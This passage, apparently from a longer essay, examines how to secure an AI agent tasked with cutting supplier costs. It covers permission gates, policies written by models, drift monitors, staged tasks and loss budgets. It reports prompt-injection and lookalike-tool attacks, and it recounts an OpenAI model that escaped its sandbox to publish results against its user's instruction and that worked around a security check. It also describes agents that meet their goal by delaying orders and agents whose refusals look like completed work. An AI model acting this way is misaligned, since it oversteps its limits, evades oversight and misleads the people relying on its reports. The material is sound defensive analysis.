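The agent could still reveal Marlow's prices to one of the three approved firms, because the rule limits the address and not the content of the email.

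On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. In that test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every new permission to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the result reflects how well the model wrote the policies. The first policy without updates lowered the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, no attack succeeded.

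Only 6% of the updates added permissions, so the reviewer had little to do. But many AgentDojo requests state their goals clearly, while the supplier task consists mainly of discoveries like the one in step 2. If the company refuses all new permissions, the agent can study the costs but not reduce them, and if it approves them all, the guarantee is lost. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen its limits when a tool result contains an attack. The approval step prevents this only if the reviewer notices the problem.

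Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid options. This gap is minor for an agent that pays invoices, but these attacks may be the most likely kind against an agent that chooses suppliers, since every supplier has a reason to try one.

### Tools that nobody listed

Allow-lists also depend on knowing the tools in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents combine tools during a run and can visit any web address, so no fixed list can cover their possible actions. A script the agent writes to compare prices is in effect a new tool, and so is the ordering system of a supplier it found that morning.

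A gate can refuse unknown tools, as Progent does by default, but then the agent can't order from the new supplier. Letting a model decide which new tools to trust is risky. On ASB, a second set of attacks, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell the two apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. Rules they wrote by hand with that knowledge stopped every attack.

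### Steps compiled from a conversation

Some open-ended work gains structure once the user explains it. The projects in which Zhang and colleagues found a gate so effective mostly involved procurement, with steps such as collecting requirements, requesting quotes, choosing a vendor and placing the order. A language model compiled the user's brief into a list of these steps, each marked open, blocked, done or cancelled, without a developer writing any rules for the project.

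The user then asked for steps out of order over 44 turns, cancelled one step and changed the dependencies of others. The gate allowed only open steps and finished steps that the user had explicitly asked to repeat.

Like any gate, this one can block a wrong action but can't make the agent take the right one. In ten sets of runs with the larger model, Zhang and colleagues counted 68 cases in which the agent failed to carry out a required step. In 35 of them, the compiled list wrongly marked the step as blocked. In 17, the agent declined a step that the system had instructed it to carry out, and in 16 it used the wrong code or order number.

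A refusal can also go unnoticed. With a smaller model, 70 of 86 refused steps looked like completed work in the agent's reply to the user. This stopped when the gate reported each refusal in the same turn.

The gate also depends on a model that matches each request to a step. After another model reworded the requests, the matching was still right about 98% of the time, but the gate's success rate fell from 100% to 78%, because one misread request can spoil a whole project. In the free-text test, enforcement lowered a smaller model's score from 0.63 to 0.55. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct.

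In tests with working tools, the smaller model also failed by carrying out steps the user had not requested. When asked for a blocked step, the agent completed the missing earlier steps and then the requested one. The gate allowed each call because each step was open by the time the agent reached it. In a purchase, an agent asked to place the order could choose the vendor itself. A stricter gate that allowed only the requested step prevented this and raised the success rate from 88% to 96%.

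This approach needs a brief that lists the steps, which "reduce our supplier costs" does not do. Zhang and colleagues also leave out budgets, expiry dates and conflicting obligations, which a purchasing department deals with all the time. Their method is useful for the supplier task only after someone has turned the goal into a project with defined steps.

### Who checks a policy that a model wrote

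A policy written by a model can be valid code and still have the wrong meaning, as VIGIL's false alarms showed. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested policies that a model wrote in a single attempt. Of those meant to forbid an action, 62.5% were incorrect. Of those that should have depended on who owned a record, 60% lacked that condition and so gave access to people who should not have had it.

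One answer is to have people review a simpler description of the policy and let software check the policy against it. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system in which a model proposes policies only after a reviewer has approved a plan of what they should do, and a verifier compares each proposal with the plan. The resulting policy matched an independently written one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model generated policies directly. In the completed runs, every mismatch came from the plan, which a person is supposed to review. According to the paper, the system certifies a policy against the plan, "not against intent itself".

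Another approach is to check a few fixed requirements, whatever else the policy contains. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts and revises the policies, but the system uses them only after a solver has found no way for them to violate a set of security requirements. Progent lets people write fixed policies that override the model's, so a company could permanently forbid payments to unconfirmed accounts. These methods prevent particular disasters but can't establish that the rest of the policy is sensible. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly treats its own rules as a specification that a computer can run, not as proof that the policy is complete.

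The policy also needs facts that the agent can't invent. The gates in *NOMOS* (2026) use only facts from tool results and the user's messages. With such a gate, an agent couldn't unlock a contract by claiming that the manager had agreed.

Reviewing a policy is worthwhile when a company will use it for months. But if a model writes a policy for one task and changes it several times an hour, careful review could take as long as the task itself. People can realistically check a few permanent limits, and perhaps each large new permission, but not every rule.

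### Acceptable steps that add up to a different task

Suppose the agent delays €60,000 of orders until the first week of the next quarter. Every call follows the rules and supplier costs for this quarter fall, but the company has saved nothing. The agent has replaced the goal with one that is easier to reach. It might also read staff contracts to look for savings, which would expand its role beyond suppliers.

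*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a monitor for such changes. Before the run, a language model lists what the agent must accomplish. At each step, the model fills in a form that covers, for example, whether the step fits the agent's role, serves the goal and rests on evidence. Fixed formulas turn the answers into three deviation scores, which accumulate over the run, so several small deviations can trigger an alarm. The model does not directly decide whether to raise the alarm.

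They tested it on 248 recorded runs from desktop, financial and clinical tasks. Of these, 80 were sound, 81 drifted from the task at a known step, and 87 were what they call pseudo-consistent, meaning the agent seemed to make progress while leaving gaps open, relying on weak evidence or continuing after it had finished. The table shows averages over three models and the three kinds of task. F1 combines the share of bad runs that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

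| Monitor | F1 on drift | F1 on pseudo-consistency | Sound runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new monitor | 86.2 | 34.3 | 99.1% |
| AgentSpec, three default rules | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.1% |
| AgentAuditor, a judge that reads the whole run | 29.5 | 0.7 | 99.6% |
| MAS-Shield, a stricter step-by-step check | 66.0 | 67.9 | 3.4% |

AgentSpec's score of zero is fair evidence that generic rules miss drift in roles and goals, but it does not show how well task-specific rules would do. He et al. acknowledge that they tested each system with its default settings. AgentSpec's three rules covered deleting files, sending data out by one type of web request and opening system files. A rule written for the task, such as "read only supplier contracts", could have caught some of the drift.

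The test also favours the new monitor, because its designers built the drifting runs around role, goal and evidence, the same three things the monitor scores. The runs averaged only 7.9 steps, which is short for research on long tasks. Alarms may also come too late to prevent a harmful step, such as signing a contract. On the desktop tasks with one of the models, 15 of 23 alarms came after the first step that departed from the task.

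Pseudo-consistency was much harder to detect when the environment gave no clear sign that the task was complete. With GPT-4o, the monitor caught 30 of 31 such runs on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows whether a setting has changed. It caught 1 of 26 on financial tasks and 1 of 30 on clinical ones, where an unnecessary check looks much like a careful one. He and colleagues argue that changing the threshold can't solve this, because the trace lacks the necessary information. The supplier task is closer to the financial cases, because it may not be clear whether a new contract saves money until the goods arrive.

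### Pausing a long run

OpenAI already monitors whole runs. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user had told it to post results only in an internal channel. It spent about an hour finding a way past its sandbox and published them on a public site, because it was following the project's instructions for contributors to post there. In another, it worked around a security check that had blocked it. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable on its own even when nobody would approve of the whole sequence.

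OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and either stops the work or lets it continue.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI gives no rates for misses or false alarms. It says the first version was deliberately cautious and it has since tried to reduce needless interruptions.

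OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The day after publishing this account, it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The breach happened in separate hacking tests, so it doesn't contradict the account, but a monitor protects only the runs it covers.

In the supplier task, such a monitor might detect that the agent had moved from comparing prices to delaying orders. It would still be fallible, with the limits described earlier. Its main advantage is that a pause does little harm if the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible, so the company should schedule irreversible steps late in the work.

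### Narrower tasks and checkable stages

The simplest response is to give the agent a narrower task. The company could replace "reduce our supplier costs" with "find products whose price has risen by more than 5% in a year, and draft a request for a new quote". The agent then needs access only to the ledger, the contracts and a folder for drafts, and a person can check every result against an invoice. But the agent would not suggest cancelling a service or combining two orders, which might save more than any new quote.

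Dividing the task into stages preserves more of the original goal. Each stage has its own permissions and ends with something the company can check.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse spending | Read the ledger and contracts | The categories add up to the ledger's total |
| Find alternatives | Read public websites, with no access to contracts | Every price has a source and refers to a comparable product |
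| Propose changes | Write a plan from the earlier results | A manager approves the suppliers, quantities and terms |
| Request quotes | Send approved text to approved addresses | Each quote comes from one of those suppliers |
| Switch supplier | Sign contracts on the approved terms | Staff have confirmed the new bank account |

Most of the earlier methods work again at the last two stages, because the tools are known, the plan is fixed, and a gate can compare each contract with the manager's approval. Because the first two stages are separate, the agent that reads suppliers' websites has no contract to leak. Most of the open-ended judgement is in the proposal, which a person can consider as a whole, and people seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests.

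The company loses flexibility. If a supplier answers a request for a quote with an unexpected offer, such as a discount for sharing deliveries with a neighbouring firm, the agent has to return to the proposal stage and wait. The checks also miss some errors. Spending categories can add up to the right total even if the agent has put half the printing costs under marketing. A supplier's website may also have influenced which alternatives the agent found, so the manager may approve the best option on a list that leaves out better ones.

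### Exploration that the company can undo

Within a stage, the company can let the agent explore freely as long as it can undo everything the agent does. The agent could work on a copy of the ledger, write scripts in a sandbox and simulate a year of orders with different suppliers. The company doesn't need a rule for each of these actions. When the agent finishes, the company keeps the proposal and deletes the rest.

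It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. Even reading a website can leak confidential information, because the address the agent requests may contain it, and the leak can't be undone. It is safer to have a separate program collect price lists and give the agent copies, but then the agent can't follow a promising link on its own.

Memory can also outlast the sandbox. Jing and colleagues note that failures are much harder to undo once agents share memory. The exploring agent therefore needs its own memory, which the company deletes with the sandbox. Only the proposal should leave the sandbox.

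Simulating actions on a copy of the ledger can't show the agent how anyone will react, such as whether Marlow would lower its price if the company threatened to leave. The sandbox may also fail, and even a perfect sandbox can let a misleading proposal through.

### Bounding consequences instead of actions

When the company can't list the bad actions, it can still limit how much all the actions together may cost. Let w(a) be the largest loss that the company expects action a could cause, and let B be the most it is willing to lose. Before each action, a gate adds w(a) to the amounts already reserved and refuses the action if the total would exceed B. The rule is

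w(a₁) + w(a₂) + … + w(aₙ) ≤ B.

This is a safety property, like a daily spending cap. The gate doesn't need to know whether a contract is wise, only what the company could lose by signing it. Suppose B is €25,000 for the quarter:

| Action | Amount reserved | Total reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Two trial orders of €1,500 each | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| A three-month packaging contract at €3,000 a month | €9,000, plus €2,000 for returning to the old supplier | €14,000 |
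| A three-month cleaning contract on the same terms | €11,000 | €25,000 |
| Any further contract | None, because the gate refuses it | €25,000 |

When a trial order arrives as described and an employee confirms the delivery, the company can release the €1,500 it reserved. All the agents must draw on the same budget, because ten runs with separate budgets of €25,000 each could lose €250,000.

The limit restricts good decisions as much as bad ones. If each new contract costs €600 a month less than the old one, the two contracts save €3,600 in the quarter. A third might save far more, but the gate would still block it until the company released some of the reserve. Short contracts keep the reserves small, but suppliers often offer their best prices on long ones.

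The calculation also depends on someone's estimate of each possible loss, and losses that occur together may exceed the sum of those estimates. If the agent replaces both the main and backup packaging suppliers, and both replacements deliver late, the company may be unable to ship anything, which could cost far more than the two contracts. A rule that only one supplier of each product may change at a time would help, but someone has to think of it, so the problem of listing rules remains, though it is smaller.

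Some consequences have no sensible price. It costs nothing to send an email that reveals Marlow's terms to a competitor or insults a supplier of twenty years. The company can have staff approve every outgoing message, which slows negotiations, or it can keep the most sensitive contracts from the agent. Without those contracts, the agent can't tell whether a new quote is better than the price the company already pays.
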